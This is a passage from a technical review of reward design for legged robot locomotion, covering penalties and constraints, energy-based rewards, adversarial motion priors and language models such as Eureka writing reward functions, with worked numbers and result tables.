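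The figures also raise doubts about the gait of the robot that walked straight. It earned almost no reward for air time and never progressed to steeper slopes, while the drifting robot did. Singh and Makhabel plot a gait with alternating steps, so their robot can step, but the penalties may have suppressed stepping along with drift. A two-legged robot sways a little with every step, so a heavy penalty on sideways motion favours small steps or none.

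### When standing still pays

Most penalties in this section cost a motionless robot nothing. If walking costs too much, the best policy is to stand.

Suppose the command is 0.5 m/s and the velocity-tracking term has σ² = 0.25. A robot that walks at the commanded speed earns 1. A motionless robot has an error of 0.5 and earns exp(−0.25/0.25), or 0.37. Walking earns only 0.63 more, so if the penalties for walking exceed 0.63 per step, standing earns the higher total.

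At slower commanded speeds, smaller penalties can stop the robot walking. At 0.1 m/s a motionless robot earns 0.96, so penalties above 0.04 are enough. MicroDuck shows this pattern. Singh and Makhabel report that its gait turns into standing in place at commands below about 0.15 m/s, and they work around the problem by raising small forward commands to 0.25 m/s. Weak motors may also play a part.

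The danger is greatest early in training. A practised walk might incur penalties of 0.3 per step, well under the limit of 0.63, while the first clumsy attempts incur 1 or more. A policy can therefore settle on standing before it learns to walk well. Singh and Makhabel start the penalty on abrupt changes in the policy's output at a weight of −0.1 and strengthen it to −0.4 during training, so that the penalty doesn't suppress early exploration.

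### Sums, products and exponentials

Adding penalties to the task reward can also make falling over worthwhile. Suppose a clumsy robot's total reward is −0.2 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, carrying on indefinitely is worth −0.2/(1 − 0.99), or −20. If a fall ends the trial, falling at once is worth about 0.

Multiplying scores is stricter than adding them because the robot can't make up for neglecting one part of the task by excelling at another. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a position score by an orientation score to train a simulated four-legged robot to place its arm's gripper at a target. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same sum as two scores of 0.5, but their product is 0.09 instead of 0.25. But when one score is close to zero, improving the other barely changes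 the product, so training receives little guidance. The paper reduces this problem by using a wider tolerance while the error is large.

The exponential formula that Margolis and Agrawal use, described earlier, can be written as

r = r_task × exp(−cP)

P is the total of the penalties, and c is 0.02. One reason for choosing this formula is that the reward stays positive, so the robot never gains by falling early. But standing still can earn more than walking. At a command of 0.5 m/s, a motionless robot that incurs no penalties earns 0.37, and a robot that walks at exactly that speed earns exp(−cP). Standing still earns more once cP exceeds 1, which at c = 0.02 means a total penalty above 50.

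The table compares the two methods at other speeds, again with σ² = 0.25. The sum is the tracking reward minus cP, which puts the penalties on the same scale.

| Command | Tracking reward for standing | Standing wins in a sum if cP exceeds | Standing wins in the exponential form if cP exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 m/s | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.37 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
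| 1.0 m/s | 0.02 | 0.98 | 4.00 |

The exponential form allows much larger penalties at high speeds but only slightly larger ones at low speeds. Adding a turning-rate reward narrows this advantage, because a motionless robot told to walk straight ahead earns that reward in full. If the turning reward is worth half as much as the velocity reward, the threshold at 0.5 m/s falls from 1.00 to about 0.55.

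### A price or a limit

Each of these methods sets a price on bad behaviour. If a fault brings in more reward than it costs, training favours the fault. A constraint works differently: it excludes every policy that exceeds a limit, whatever reward that policy earns. The usual formulation is

maximise J(π) subject to J_k(π) ≤ d_k for every k

J(π) is the policy's expected total reward, J_k(π) is its expected total of some unwanted quantity, such as slip, and d_k is the limit.

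Suppose a robot could learn any of three gaits. A sliding gait earns 10 and slips at 0.30 m/s on average, an ordinary walk earns 9.5 and slips at 0.08 m/s, and a timid walk earns 7 and slips at 0.02 m/s. A limit of 0.1 m/s on average slip excludes the sliding gait, so the ordinary walk is the best choice. A penalty of w times the slip selects the ordinary walk only if w is between about 2.3 and 42, a range the engineer doesn't know in advance. If another change doubles all the rewards, that range doubles too, while the limit stays at 0.1 m/s.

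Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, compare penalties with constraints on a simulated quadruped. They first rewarded the robot for moving forward faster than 1 m/s and penalised torque. It touched the ground with parts other than its feet, its feet slipped, and it didn't trot. They tried to correct these faults one after another with penalties, then started again with three constraints. Parts other than the feet could touch something in at most 2.5% of time steps, average foot slip could not exceed 0.1 m/s, and the feet could depart from a trotting schedule at most 2.5% of the time.

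| Round | Change | Velocity reward | Body contact | Foot slip (m/s) | Gait mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 0.94 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| Penalty 1 | Contact weight 1 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Penalty 2 | Contact weight 100 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 2.10 | 0.50 |
| Penalty 3 | Contact weight 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.23 | 0.49 |
| Penalty 4 | Slip weight 1 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.28 | 0.50 |
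| Penalty 5 | Slip weight 100 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Penalty 6 | Slip weight 10,000 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Penalty 7 | Slip weight 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Penalty 8 | Gait weight 100 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Penalty 9 | Gait weight 10,000 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Constraint 1 | Contact limit 0.025 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.44 | 0.51 |
| Constraint 2 | Slip limit 0.1 m/s | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
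| Constraint 3 | Gait limit 0.025 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.024 |

Three rounds with constraints gave a better result than nine with penalties. The penalties also interfered with one another. In round 2, a heavier contact penalty almost eliminated body contact but raised the slip from 0.96 to 2.10 m/s. In round 8, adding a gait penalty pushed the slip back above 0.1 m/s, where it stayed.

The number of rounds depends on the engineer's guesses, and better starting weights would have saved several. Kim and colleagues were also testing their own method. A limit of 0.1 m/s has a physical meaning, unlike a weight of 1,000, and that advantage doesn't depend on luck.

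Their algorithm enforces limits by maximising

J(π) + Σ log(d_k − J_k(π))/t

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as a policy approaches a limit, so the penalty for further slip keeps rising until no reward can offset it. The constant t controls how suddenly this happens. At t = 10 the robot stayed far inside its limits but followed commands less well, and at t = 1,000 it exceeded some limits. Kim and colleagues use t = 100. An untrained policy breaks most limits, which leaves the logarithm undefined, so the program sets temporary limits just above the current values and tightens them as the policy improves.

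In their main experiments, Kim and colleagues used three reward terms and eleven constraints to train seven robots weighing 11 to 135 kg, six quadrupeds and the humanoid Atlas. For each robot, they retuned only the torque weight and adjusted some limits to suit its body. For comparison, they tuned a conventional twelve-term reward for their quadruped Raibo and applied it to ANYmal C, which is twice as heavy. ANYmal C followed commands poorly and held its joints far from their preferred angles, because the joint-deviation penalty that worked on Raibo was too weak for it. The constraints carried over without this problem. During about 25 minutes of outdoor walking, the real Raibo kept its joint angles, speeds and torques within their limits more than 99% of the time.

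### Ending the reward when the robot breaks a rule

Kim and colleagues' method needs an additional neural network to predict future violations. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, avoid this by treating a violation as a chance that the robot's reward ends. The title stands for "constraints as terminations". At each step the program computes

δ = max over i of pᵢ × min(cᵢ/cᵢ_max, 1)

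Here cᵢ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, or zero if it complies, and cᵢ_max is a running estimate of the largest recent excess. The constant pᵢ is the highest termination probability for limit i. The program multiplies the current reward and all later rewards by 1 − δ. The simulated robot keeps moving, so it can still learn to recover.

Suppose the trunk may tilt by up to 0.1 radians, the robot tilts by 0.15, the largest recent excess is 0.2, and p is 0.25. Then δ is 0.25 × 0.05/0.2, or about 0.06. One such step reduces the value of future rewards by about 6%. If the robot tilts this much at every step and otherwise earns a reward of 1 per step, its total value falls from 99 to about 13.

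Because a violation removes a share of future reward, multiplying every reward by ten doesn't make violations more attractive. But a small violation can still increase the total value. With a discount factor of 0.99, a constant 1% chance of termination halves the total value, so a violation that more than doubles the reward at each step still produces a net gain.

Chane-Sane and colleagues trained the small quadruped Solo-12 with more than 60 such limits. They set p to 1 for knee or trunk contact and for foot forces above 50 newtons, and raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for the other limits. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues, who use the same method, say that p = 1 removes all later reward after any violation. That is true of contact, which either happens or doesn't. For quantities that vary by degree, such as foot force, the formula removes all later reward only when the excess reaches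 the largest recent excess, so a force slightly over 50 newtons removes only part of it.

When Chane-Sane and colleagues enforced every rule more strictly by setting p to 1, the robot failed to learn and earned no reward, probably because an untrained robot always breaks some rule. With their graded version, the robot exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time on flat simulated ground, compared with 8% for an alternative similar to Kim and colleagues' approach.

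The limits on trunk tilt, hip angle and the number of feet on the ground describe a tidy walk on flat ground, so the program switches them off on uneven terrain. Chane-Sane and colleagues tested the effect on the real robot, with 40 attempts at each obstacle for each version.

| Obstacle | Style rules always on | Style rules on flat ground only | The same, with velocity as a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
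| Stairs, facing forwards | 50% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Stairs, walking sideways | 40% | 42.5% | 85% |
| Slope | 30% | 97.5% | 95% |
| Platform as high as the trunk | 17.5% | 77.5% | 85% |
| Average | 34.4% | 79.4% | 90.6% |

Requiring a robot to keep its trunk level improves walking on flat ground but prevents it from climbing onto a platform, which requires tilting the trunk.

In the version with a velocity reward, the robot often did not walk over the sideways stairs, apparently because it could stand still there without breaking any rule. On flat ground, standing on four feet breaks the rule that only two may touch the ground during a walk, but that rule is off on stairs. In the last column, the robot has to keep its velocity within 0.2 m/s of the command, so standing still is a violation at all but the slowest commands. Success doubled, although the robot exceeded its torque limit 1.7% of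 the time on average, up from 0.5%. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that it tried more unsafe movements to satisfy the velocity rule.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues found a flaw in combining terminations with ordinary penalties. Suppose a burst of torque breaks a limit and also incurs a power penalty of 0.4. If δ is 0.25, the program multiplies that penalty by 0.75, reducing it to 0.3. If δ is 1, the penalty disappears. The power penalty therefore shrinks exactly when the robot is violating a limit. The researchers replace each penalty with a reward that is never negative and has an upper bound, such as exp(−P), so that a violation always reduces the robot's reward. Their lunar robot violated soft limits for as little as a tenth of the time that a robot trained without constraints did, and it broke no hard limits. They still describe soft constraints as strong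 preferences, not guarantees.

Other researchers have applied constraints to more aspects of movement. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) sets separate limits on jerky movement for the upper and lower body at every time step, and the resulting policy worked on a real G1 across varied terrain. *ECO* (2026) limits a humanoid's energy use and the asymmetry of its gait. It uses a Lagrangian method, which raises the weight of a penalty while the robot exceeds the limit and lowers it afterwards. Kim and colleagues and Chane-Sane and colleagues warn that Lagrangian methods can make training unstable. An earlier reward for human-like gait subtracted effort and "pain" from a velocity reward, and its weights required an extensive search. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reformulates that problem with constraints.

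Penalties also remain in use. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) keeps them but adapts their weights, which spares the engineer rounds of tuning like those in Kim and colleagues' comparison. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) lets an operator adjust limits after training. That could help with rules like Solo-12's level trunk, which suit some terrains but not others.

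### What the rules leave open

A constraint guarantees nothing about quantities it doesn't cover. When Kim and colleagues limited body contact, average foot slip rose from 1.10 to 1.44 m/s. They then limited slip, but the robot still didn't trot. They could add the missing constraints because they had already seen the faults. Nobody can list every bad gait in advance, and training explores far more movements than an engineer can imagine.

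Constraints leave fewer gaps when they specify what the robot may do and forbid everything else. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* uses a penalty for contact at the thighs and shins that does not cover other parts of the body. Kim and colleagues allow only contact between the feet and the ground, which also rules out one leg striking another. Setting a permitted range for every joint works the same way. These rules still cover only the quantities the engineer thought to measure.

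Penalties can also encourage new faults. The force penalty in *Isaac Sim-to-Real* grows with the square of each foot's load. A robot weighing 118 newtons, about as much as a Go1, incurs a penalty of 0.07 per step when standing evenly on four feet and 0.14 when standing on two. The term therefore discourages stamping but slightly favours keeping every foot down, which is how shuffling begins. Penalising joint deviation has a similar side effect, because long strides take the legs further from their preferred angles than short ones. A limit like Solo-12's 50 newtons avoids part of this problem because it ignores ordinary loads below it.

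The termination formula also has a weakness, because it uses only the worst violation at each step. A robot that is already tilting badly loses no more reward if its joints also turn slightly too fast, so fixing the smaller fault brings no benefit until the larger one is gone.

A policy could exploit even a reward meant to prevent standing still. Singh and Makhabel trained a separate policy to steer MicroDuck through a maze, with a penalty of 0.5 for hitting a wall. To discourage it from standing still to avoid collisions, they added 0.02 for every step at more than 0.05 m/s. A robot that walked in circles for all 600 steps could collect at most 12 points from this bonus. Reaching the exit earns 100, so circling isn't worthwhile, but if the bonus were 0.2 per step, circling could earn up to 120.

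## Letting effort or recorded motion supply what was left unsaid

Every reward term described so far depends on an engineer noticing a fault or naming a feature of the gait. Two other methods avoid this. One penalizes energy use, which lowers the reward for many wasteful gaits without anyone having to identify them. The other rewards the robot for resembling recorded movement, which already contains the details that "walk forward" leaves out.

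### Why walking and running are cheap

The usual measure of economy is the cost of transport:

C = E / (mgd)

E is the energy used, m is the robot's mass, g is gravitational acceleration and d is the distance travelled. Dividing by weight and distance makes bodies of different sizes comparable. The Unitree A1 weighs about 118 newtons, so if it uses 59 joules to travel one metre, its cost of transport is 0.5.

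In *Computer optimization of a minimal biped model discovers walking and running*, Srinivasan and Ruina (2006) looked for the gait that minimises this cost in a model body with all its mass at a single point. Its two legs weigh nothing and can lengthen, shorten and push. Only one foot can touch the ground at a time, and only positive work by the legs counts as energy. A computer searched over the ways a leg could push during a step, with no gait specified in advance.

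The search always ended at one of three gaits. At low speeds the body vaulted over a stiff leg, as in walking. At high speeds it bounced from one flight to the next, as in running. At speeds in between it combined vaulting with short flights, a gait that people seem to rarely use. A leg does no work while its length stays constant or while it exerts no force, so the gaits that require the least work consist almost entirely of vaulting or flight, and brief pushes do all the work.

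The cost of running in this model is

C = D / (8V²)

D is the step length divided by the leg length l, and V is the speed divided by √(gl). With one-metre legs and half-metre steps, running at 1.6 m/s takes about 0.24 units of work per unit of weight and distance, while walking takes about 0.02. At 4.7 m/s running takes about 0.03, and walking is impossible because the body would leave the ground. Keeping the body perfectly level takes about 0.07 at either speed and never requires the least work. A strong penalty on vertical motion can therefore push a robot away from an economical walk.

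The model also shows that a preference for low energy use leaves much of the gait unspecified. Srinivasan and Ruina had to fix the step length, because otherwise the energy used fell towards zero as the steps became tiny. They also had to limit the leg length, or the legs acted like the spokes of a giant wheel, and fix the speed, or the body saved energy by pausing on one leg. Tiny steps take almost no energy here only because the model's legs have no mass. Swinging a real leg takes energy, which discourages quick shuffling, but the task still has to specify a speed.

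### Gaits from an energy penalty

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, applied the same idea to the A1. Their reward has no term for foot contact, posture or rhythm:

r = 20v* − 20|v_x − v*| − v_y² − ω² − 0.04P

Here v* is the target speed, v_x and v_y are the forward and sideways speeds, ω is the turning rate, and P is the total mechanical power of the twelve motors. The first term is a bonus for staying upright. When the robot is motionless, the second term exactly cancels this bonus, so the total reward is about zero. A robot walking at exactly 0.375 m/s receives 7.5 and loses only about 0.5 for energy use. Even so, the policy first learned to stand still, about 500 updates into a run of 15,000, and only then began to move.

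Fu and colleagues used the same settings to train a separate policy for each of three speeds. They compared the policies' energy use with that of a conventional controller that follows a programmed contact sequence.

| Target speed | Gait that emerged | Energy per metre, learned | Energy per metre, programmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | Four-beat walk | 30.7 | 87.0 |
| 0.9 m/s | Trot | 41.2 | 77.2 |
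| 1.5 m/s | Bounce, with all four feet landing almost together | 90.7 | 93.9 |

If these figures are in joules, the learned gaits have costs of transport of about 0.26, 0.35 and 0.77. The energy savings at the lower speeds are large partly because the conventional controller doesn't optimise the swing of the legs for energy. The real robot used the same contact sequences as the simulated one.

Without the energy term, every policy tapped its feet rapidly, a gait that could burn out the motors. With it, torque, foot slip and joint speed all fell during training, although the reward penalised none of them, so the single term had much of the effect of several hand-written penalties.

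Minimising energy was not enough by itself. Fu and colleagues trained on slightly uneven ground, which made the robot lift its feet. When they used flat ground, all ten runs produced tilted, unstable gaits. A single policy trained across all speeds also learned only to walk and trot, and kept trotting at speeds where trotting wastes energy. They recovered the third gait by first training that policy to imitate the three specialised policies.

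### Energy and operating limits without gait rules

*LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to rough terrain. It rewards a Go2 for tracking the commanded velocity and penalizes mechanical power. Soft constraints, enforced with Chane-Sane and colleagues' termination method, limit joint torque, speed and acceleration, as well as abrupt commands and trunk tilt. The robot receives a height map of the ground around it. The reward has no target for air time, foot clearance or the number of feet on the ground. The power penalty starts at zero and grows over 12,000 updates, so the robot can learn to move before the penalty becomes large.

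The researchers removed or added one component at a time. In the table, terrain level measures how far the robot progressed through increasingly difficult ground, and the last column gives the share of time it exceeded the worst-affected limit. All versions have the height map.

| Version | Cost of transport | Terrain level | Time over limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits and energy charge | 0.28 | 3.11 | 0.5% |
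| Limits only | 1.18 | 3.72 | 0.9% |
| Limits, energy charge and gait rules | 0.43 | 2.65 | 0.9% |
| Limits and gait rules | 0.94 | 3.33 | 0.7% |
| Energy charge only | 1.53 | 2.5 | 53.4% |
| Conventional reward with many terms | 0.64 | 3.0 | 13.3% |

With limits alone, the robot used a bounding gait. Adding an energy penalty changed the gait to a trot and cut the cost of transport by 76%, but made the robot somewhat less capable on difficult terrain. When trotting, it lifted its feet 2.3 cm on flat terrain and 5.7 cm on uneven terrain.

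On the real Go2, the trotting policy completed a course with two platforms and a downward ramp in four of five attempts, and the bounding policy failed all five. A likely reason is that the bounding robot had no foot on the ground about a quarter of the time, so small timing errors mattered more. In simulation, a 20-millisecond delay raised the bounding robot's velocity error from 0.17 to 0.47 m/s and the trotting robot's from 0.19 to 0.26 m/s.

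Kordos and colleagues conclude that gait rules are unnecessary and can do harm. They tested rules on air time and the number of feet on the ground, and the robot kept bounding under them even with the energy penalty. But a bound and a trot can both keep two feet down at a time, so these rules didn't require a trot. The experiment shows that loose gait rules can preserve an inefficient gait, but it doesn't test a contact schedule that specifies the efficient one.

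Their robot also trotted at every speed, whereas Fu and colleagues obtained a walk at low speed. Kordos and colleagues suggest that the cause may be penalizing energy per second instead of per metre, but training a single policy may matter at least as much. Fu and colleagues also penalized energy per second, and their gaits merged too when one policy had to cover all speeds.

### Which gait each criterion selects

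Energy is only one possible criterion, and others lead to different gaits. Bellegarda and Ijspeert measured their eleven gaits on seven kinds of terrain, each at five levels of difficulty and four speeds from 0.5 to 2 m/s. They also compared three of the gait-choosing policies described earlier. On the flatter parts of the obstacle course, each policy relied on a gait that the other two did not use.

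| Criterion to minimise | Distinctive gait on flatter ground |
|---|---|
| Power | Lateral-sequence walk, in which each hind foot lands before the front foot on the same side |
| Rotation of the body | Trot |
| Joint acceleration | Amble, a quick four-beat gait |

All three policies used bounding gaits more at higher speeds. On wide gaps, bounds and gallops used the least energy and had the lowest joint acceleration. The trot was the most energy-efficient gait in only about a quarter of the combinations of terrain and speed, but it kept the body steadiest in more than half of them. Every gait was best on at least one criterion in some conditions, including the pronk, which minimised body rotation on a few flights of stairs.

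Choosing to minimise energy therefore affects the gait, and an engineer who cares more about a steady camera should choose a different criterion. The rankings also depend on how the robot learned the gaits. It learned all eleven gaits with the same reward, which already penalised power and body rotation, and different weights in that reward might change which gait ranks first.

### When cheap movement is unwanted

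At 1.5 m/s, the A1's energy penalty led to a gait in which all four feet land together. This gait suits the aim of saving energy, but anyone who wanted a run with alternating feet would call it hopping. When Kordos and colleagues removed the height map but kept the energy penalty, their robot held one leg stretched far in front to feel for obstacles, which they judged unsuitable for a real robot.

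The definition of energy leaves further gaps. Suppose a joint does 10 joules of work raising the body and absorbs 10 joules lowering it. Fu and colleagues' formula adds the two with their signs and gets zero. Srinivasan and Ruina count only the positive 10, while Kordos and colleagues add the sizes of both and get 20. None of the three counts the electricity a motor uses to hold a joint still, so a robot can crouch on bent knees with no energy penalty while its motors heat up. *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2026) covers this loss with a separate torque penalty based on the motors' electrical resistance.

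Increasing the energy penalty does not always help, because too strong a penalty degrades task performance and gives little guidance on how to organise a stride. In *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) instead changed the physics early in training. They tilted gravity forwards by 5 degrees, so that a simulated G1 on flat ground moved as if walking downhill, and rewarded it for using that assistance. They then gradually removed both the tilt and the extra rewards. The final policy's cost of transport was 6.8% to 15.2% lower at speeds from 0.5 to 2 m/s, with no loss of velocity tracking. Ordinary training had therefore missed a more efficient way to walk, even though its reward already penalised effort.

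### Following a recorded movement

Recorded motion supplies details that an energy penalty does not specify, such as how the arms swing or how the heel lands. The direct method is tracking, in which the reward compares the robot's pose at each moment with the pose in a reference motion, and a clock synchronizes the two.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, use a designed reference in which the hips and knees follow sine waves. The reward for each of these joints is

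r = 0.15 × (exp(−4e²) + exp(−20e²))

Here e is the error in radians. A joint exactly on target earns 0.30, one 0.1 radians off earns 0.27, and one 0.3 radians off earns 0.13. The first exponential still offers some guidance when the error is large, and the second rewards accuracy.

Tracking specifies almost everything about the gait, which can be too much. A recording of a person walking straight ahead at 1 m/s has no target poses for a robot that must turn, slow down or step over something. With many recordings, a planner has to choose which one the robot should follow at each moment. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, add that engineers must design a measure of pose error, and that one measure rarely works well for every skill. They argue that engineers usually want the character to adopt the general style of the recordings, not to copy any of them exactly.

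### Learning to pass as recorded motion

Their alternative, the adversarial motion prior, trains a classifier alongside the policy. The classifier receives two consecutive moments of movement, including the body's velocity, the joint angles and speeds, and the positions of the hands and feet. It learns to output +1 for recorded motion and −1 for motion produced by the policy. If its output is D, the policy earns a style reward of

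r_style = max(0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²)

The style reward is 1 for movement that the classifier scores as recorded (D = 1), 0.75 for movement scored midway (D = 0), and 0 for movement scored as clearly unlike the recordings (D = −1). The total is half the task reward plus half the style reward. A shuffle at the commanded speed would therefore earn about 0.5 if its D were close to −1, while a walk at the same speed with D close to 1 would earn nearly 1.

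Training alternates between the two networks. The policy learns to earn more style reward, and the classifier then learns from the policy's new movements, so it has to find subtler differences between them and the recordings. The recordings don't need labels or joint commands, and nobody has to decide which one applies. Peng, Ma and colleagues also changed a simulated character's walk to a stealthy or zombie-like one by changing the recordings and keeping the same type of task.

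*Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by the humanoid robot maker Figure, describes a commercial use of reference motion. Figure says that reinforcement learning alone may not produce the features of human walking, so it rewarded its Figure 02 robot for imitating human walking trajectories, with the heel landing first, the toes pushing off and the arms swinging in time with the legs. Other reward terms covered velocity tracking, power use and resistance to disturbances. The company reports that ten robots walked with the same network and no individual adjustments, but it gives no measurements of the gait or of energy use.

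A human-like gait is not necessarily energy-efficient for a robot. Choi and colleagues point out that motion priors compare positions and speeds, not motor work, and that a robot's motors must supply energy that human tendons would store. When they combined a motion prior with their tilted-gravity training, the cost of transport fell by 18.7% in simulation. On the real G1, the cost of transport for forward walking fell by 16.3% with the prior and by 4.5% without it, though the smaller change was within the variation between trials.

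### Movements outside the recordings

A motion prior favours whatever movements the recordings contain, which is a problem when the task requires different ones. In simulation, Kang and colleagues compared a prior with their own method on HOUND, a 45-kilogram quadruped. The reference movements came from an optimisation program and covered only flat ground. The prior succeeded about as often as their method on flat ground, but its cost of transport was higher there and on hurdles and stepping stones. They suggest that imitating flat-ground movement left the robot too little freedom to adapt.

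A policy can omit movements even when they are in the recordings. The classifier scores brief moments, so a policy may earn a high style reward by repeating the easier parts of a movement and skipping the rest, a failure known as mode collapse. In *PDM* (2026), the task reward for a humanoid's forward flip covered only trunk rotation and a stable landing on the feet, and recordings were meant to supply the rest. A policy trained with an adversarial motion prior did not complete the flip, even after much longer training. A policy trained with the paper's own method, which gives a stronger reward for matching the recordings, completed it.

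The prior is also hard to adjust. *HuMBLE* (2026) notes that training is sensitive to the scale of the rewards and the design of the classifier, and that a style reward lets an engineer influence the result only indirectly. If a robot lifts its feet too little, an engineer can raise the target in a foot-clearance term, but with a motion prior they have to find different recordings or change the balance between the style and task rewards.

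Kang and colleagues found that combining a motion prior with hand-written terms, such as the clearance term, can fail. They added their full set of style terms to the prior, including a swing height of 0.25 m, limits on slipping and a penalty whenever a moving robot did not have exactly two feet on the ground. The resulting policies followed commands poorly, relied too heavily on the reference movements or lost any coherent gait. The problem was worst with trotting data, which gave almost no successful runs on hurdles.

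The researchers' explanation is that the two kinds of reward left too few acceptable movements. The hurdles were between 0.22 and 0.79 m high. To jump one, a robot has to lift its feet far above the 0.25 m target, have all four feet off the ground at once and move in ways that don't appear in flat-ground data. Bounding data caused fewer problems because a bound already includes flight and lifts the body higher.

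Kang and colleagues' experiment is limited because they did not retune the reward weights for the combination. Other projects have combined the two methods successfully. Wu and colleagues taught a humanoid to goose-step with a motion prior and extra rewards for a straight leg, a high kick and a lifted calf, and estimate that it succeeded 97% of the time. Their robot walked mainly on flat or simple ground, and the rewards favored the same kind of movement throughout. The conflict therefore seems to arise when the recordings, the style terms and the terrain require different movements, not whenever an engineer combines the two methods.

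### Using a motion prior selectively

Wu and colleagues also vary the prior from gait to gait. Their humanoid, which has twelve motorised joints, learned five movements, each with a separate policy. The style reward could add at most 0.06 per step for walking and stair climbing, and at most 0.18 for goose-stepping, where style matters most. They removed it for running and jumping, arguing that these movements need larger and faster joint motions than their human recordings contain. All five movements worked on the real robot, with estimated success rates from 83% for jumping to 97% for goose-stepping.

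The evidence that leaving out the prior helped is weaker. The paper states that this selective approach outperformed a prior applied to all five gaits, but its training curves compare goose-stepping with the prior to jumping without it. Because those are different tasks, the curves can't show how the prior would have affected jumping. For running, the paper says only that a strong prior would probably have produced something closer to a smooth, fast walk. Kang and colleagues' hurdle results make the argument plausible, since they show a prior limiting movements that its data did not cover.

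To choose the prior by gait, someone must know in advance which movements the recordings suit. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) automates part of this choice by training one policy with several classifiers. At each training step, a simple rule based on the robot's orientation selects the classifier, so the program doesn't score a fallen robot on how closely it resembles a walking one.

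Another recent approach replaces the classifier with a generative model that learns from the recordings beforehand and then stays fixed, so engineers can reuse it for new tasks. *FMP* (2026) uses such a model to turn the robot's recent movement into an explicit reference motion, and rewards the robot for following it. Engineers can inspect that reference and apply it to only part of the body, for example to encourage human-like arm movements while leaving the legs free to adapt to the ground.

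## When a language model writes the reward from the description

Most of the reward terms described so far came from engineers who watched a robot move badly, added a term and trained again. In a 2023 survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the results were suboptimal. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites these figures to explain why the team used a language model to write rewards. A person supplies the task description, the model writes the reward as a short program, and a computer trains and tests many versions.

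Having a language model write the reward saves labour, but it makes the wording of the description matter more. An engineer who reads "walk forward" can picture the intended walk, while a language model has only the sentence, the simulator's code and whatever it has learned about walking from other text.

### How the loop works

Early systems differed in how much freedom they gave the model. In Language to Rewards, a 2023 method by Yu and colleagues, one language model fills in a template that describes the robot's motion, and a second turns that description into calls to reward functions that people have already written. Text2Reward and Eureka let the model write the reward code itself, and Eureka also searches over many candidate reward functions.

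Eureka gives GPT-4 the task description and the part of the simulator's code that lists the available measurements, such as joint positions. GPT-4 writes 16 different reward functions. Eureka trains a policy on each one and scores the policies with a separate, fixed formula called the task score. It then returns the best reward to GPT-4 with a summary of how each term changed during training, and GPT-4 writes 16 revised versions. Each run has five rounds, so five independent runs try up to 400 rewards for one task.

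Writing 16 versions at once protects against faulty code. If half of all programs failed to run, the chance of all 16 failing would be 1 in 65,536. The summary also helps, because the task score alone doesn't show which reward term caused a problem. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the task score, average performance on their nine standard robot tasks fell by 28.6%.

Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. Twenty of the tasks involved a pair of robot hands, so the figure is weak evidence about walking. It also depends on the task score, which can have the same gaps as the description.

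The follow-up project, DrEureka, for example, scores a robot on running at a target speed v* by adding up exp(−(v_x − v*)²/0.25) over a trial, where v_x is the forward speed. This is the velocity-tracking term again, so a robot that hops at the right speed scores as well as one that trots. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) also point out in *DrEureka* that a robot can often score higher in simulation by overworking its motors or moving unnaturally, so the search tends to favour rewards that leave out safety terms.

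In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), language models also derive the performance measures from the description, so no human has to write a task score. This saves more work, but an omission in the description can then affect both the reward and the test. The paper reports that results vary widely and that the average candidate fails, so finding a good reward takes several runs.

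### What a safety instruction changed

DrEureka's main change to the reward-writing step was a longer prompt. The task was to make a Go1 run at 2 m/s. The short prompt specified only the speed and direction. The longer one added that the policy would run on a real robot and described how the torso and legs should move. The table matches the phrases in the longer prompt to the terms in the reward that GPT-4 wrote.

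| Phrase in the prompt | Term in the reward |
|---|---|
| Exactly 2 m/s along the global x-axis | exp(−\|v_x − 2\|) |
| Torso near a height of 0.34 m | exp(−5\|h − 0.34\|) |
| Torso level | exp(−5‖g − g₀‖) |
| Joints away from their limits | 1 if every joint is within its limits, otherwise 0 |
| Smooth legs, little change in the policy's output | exp(−0.1‖a − a′‖) |

Here h is the torso's height, g is the direction of gravity in the robot's frame, and g₀ is that direction when the robot is level. The policy's current and previous outputs are a and a′. The total reward is the product of the five terms.

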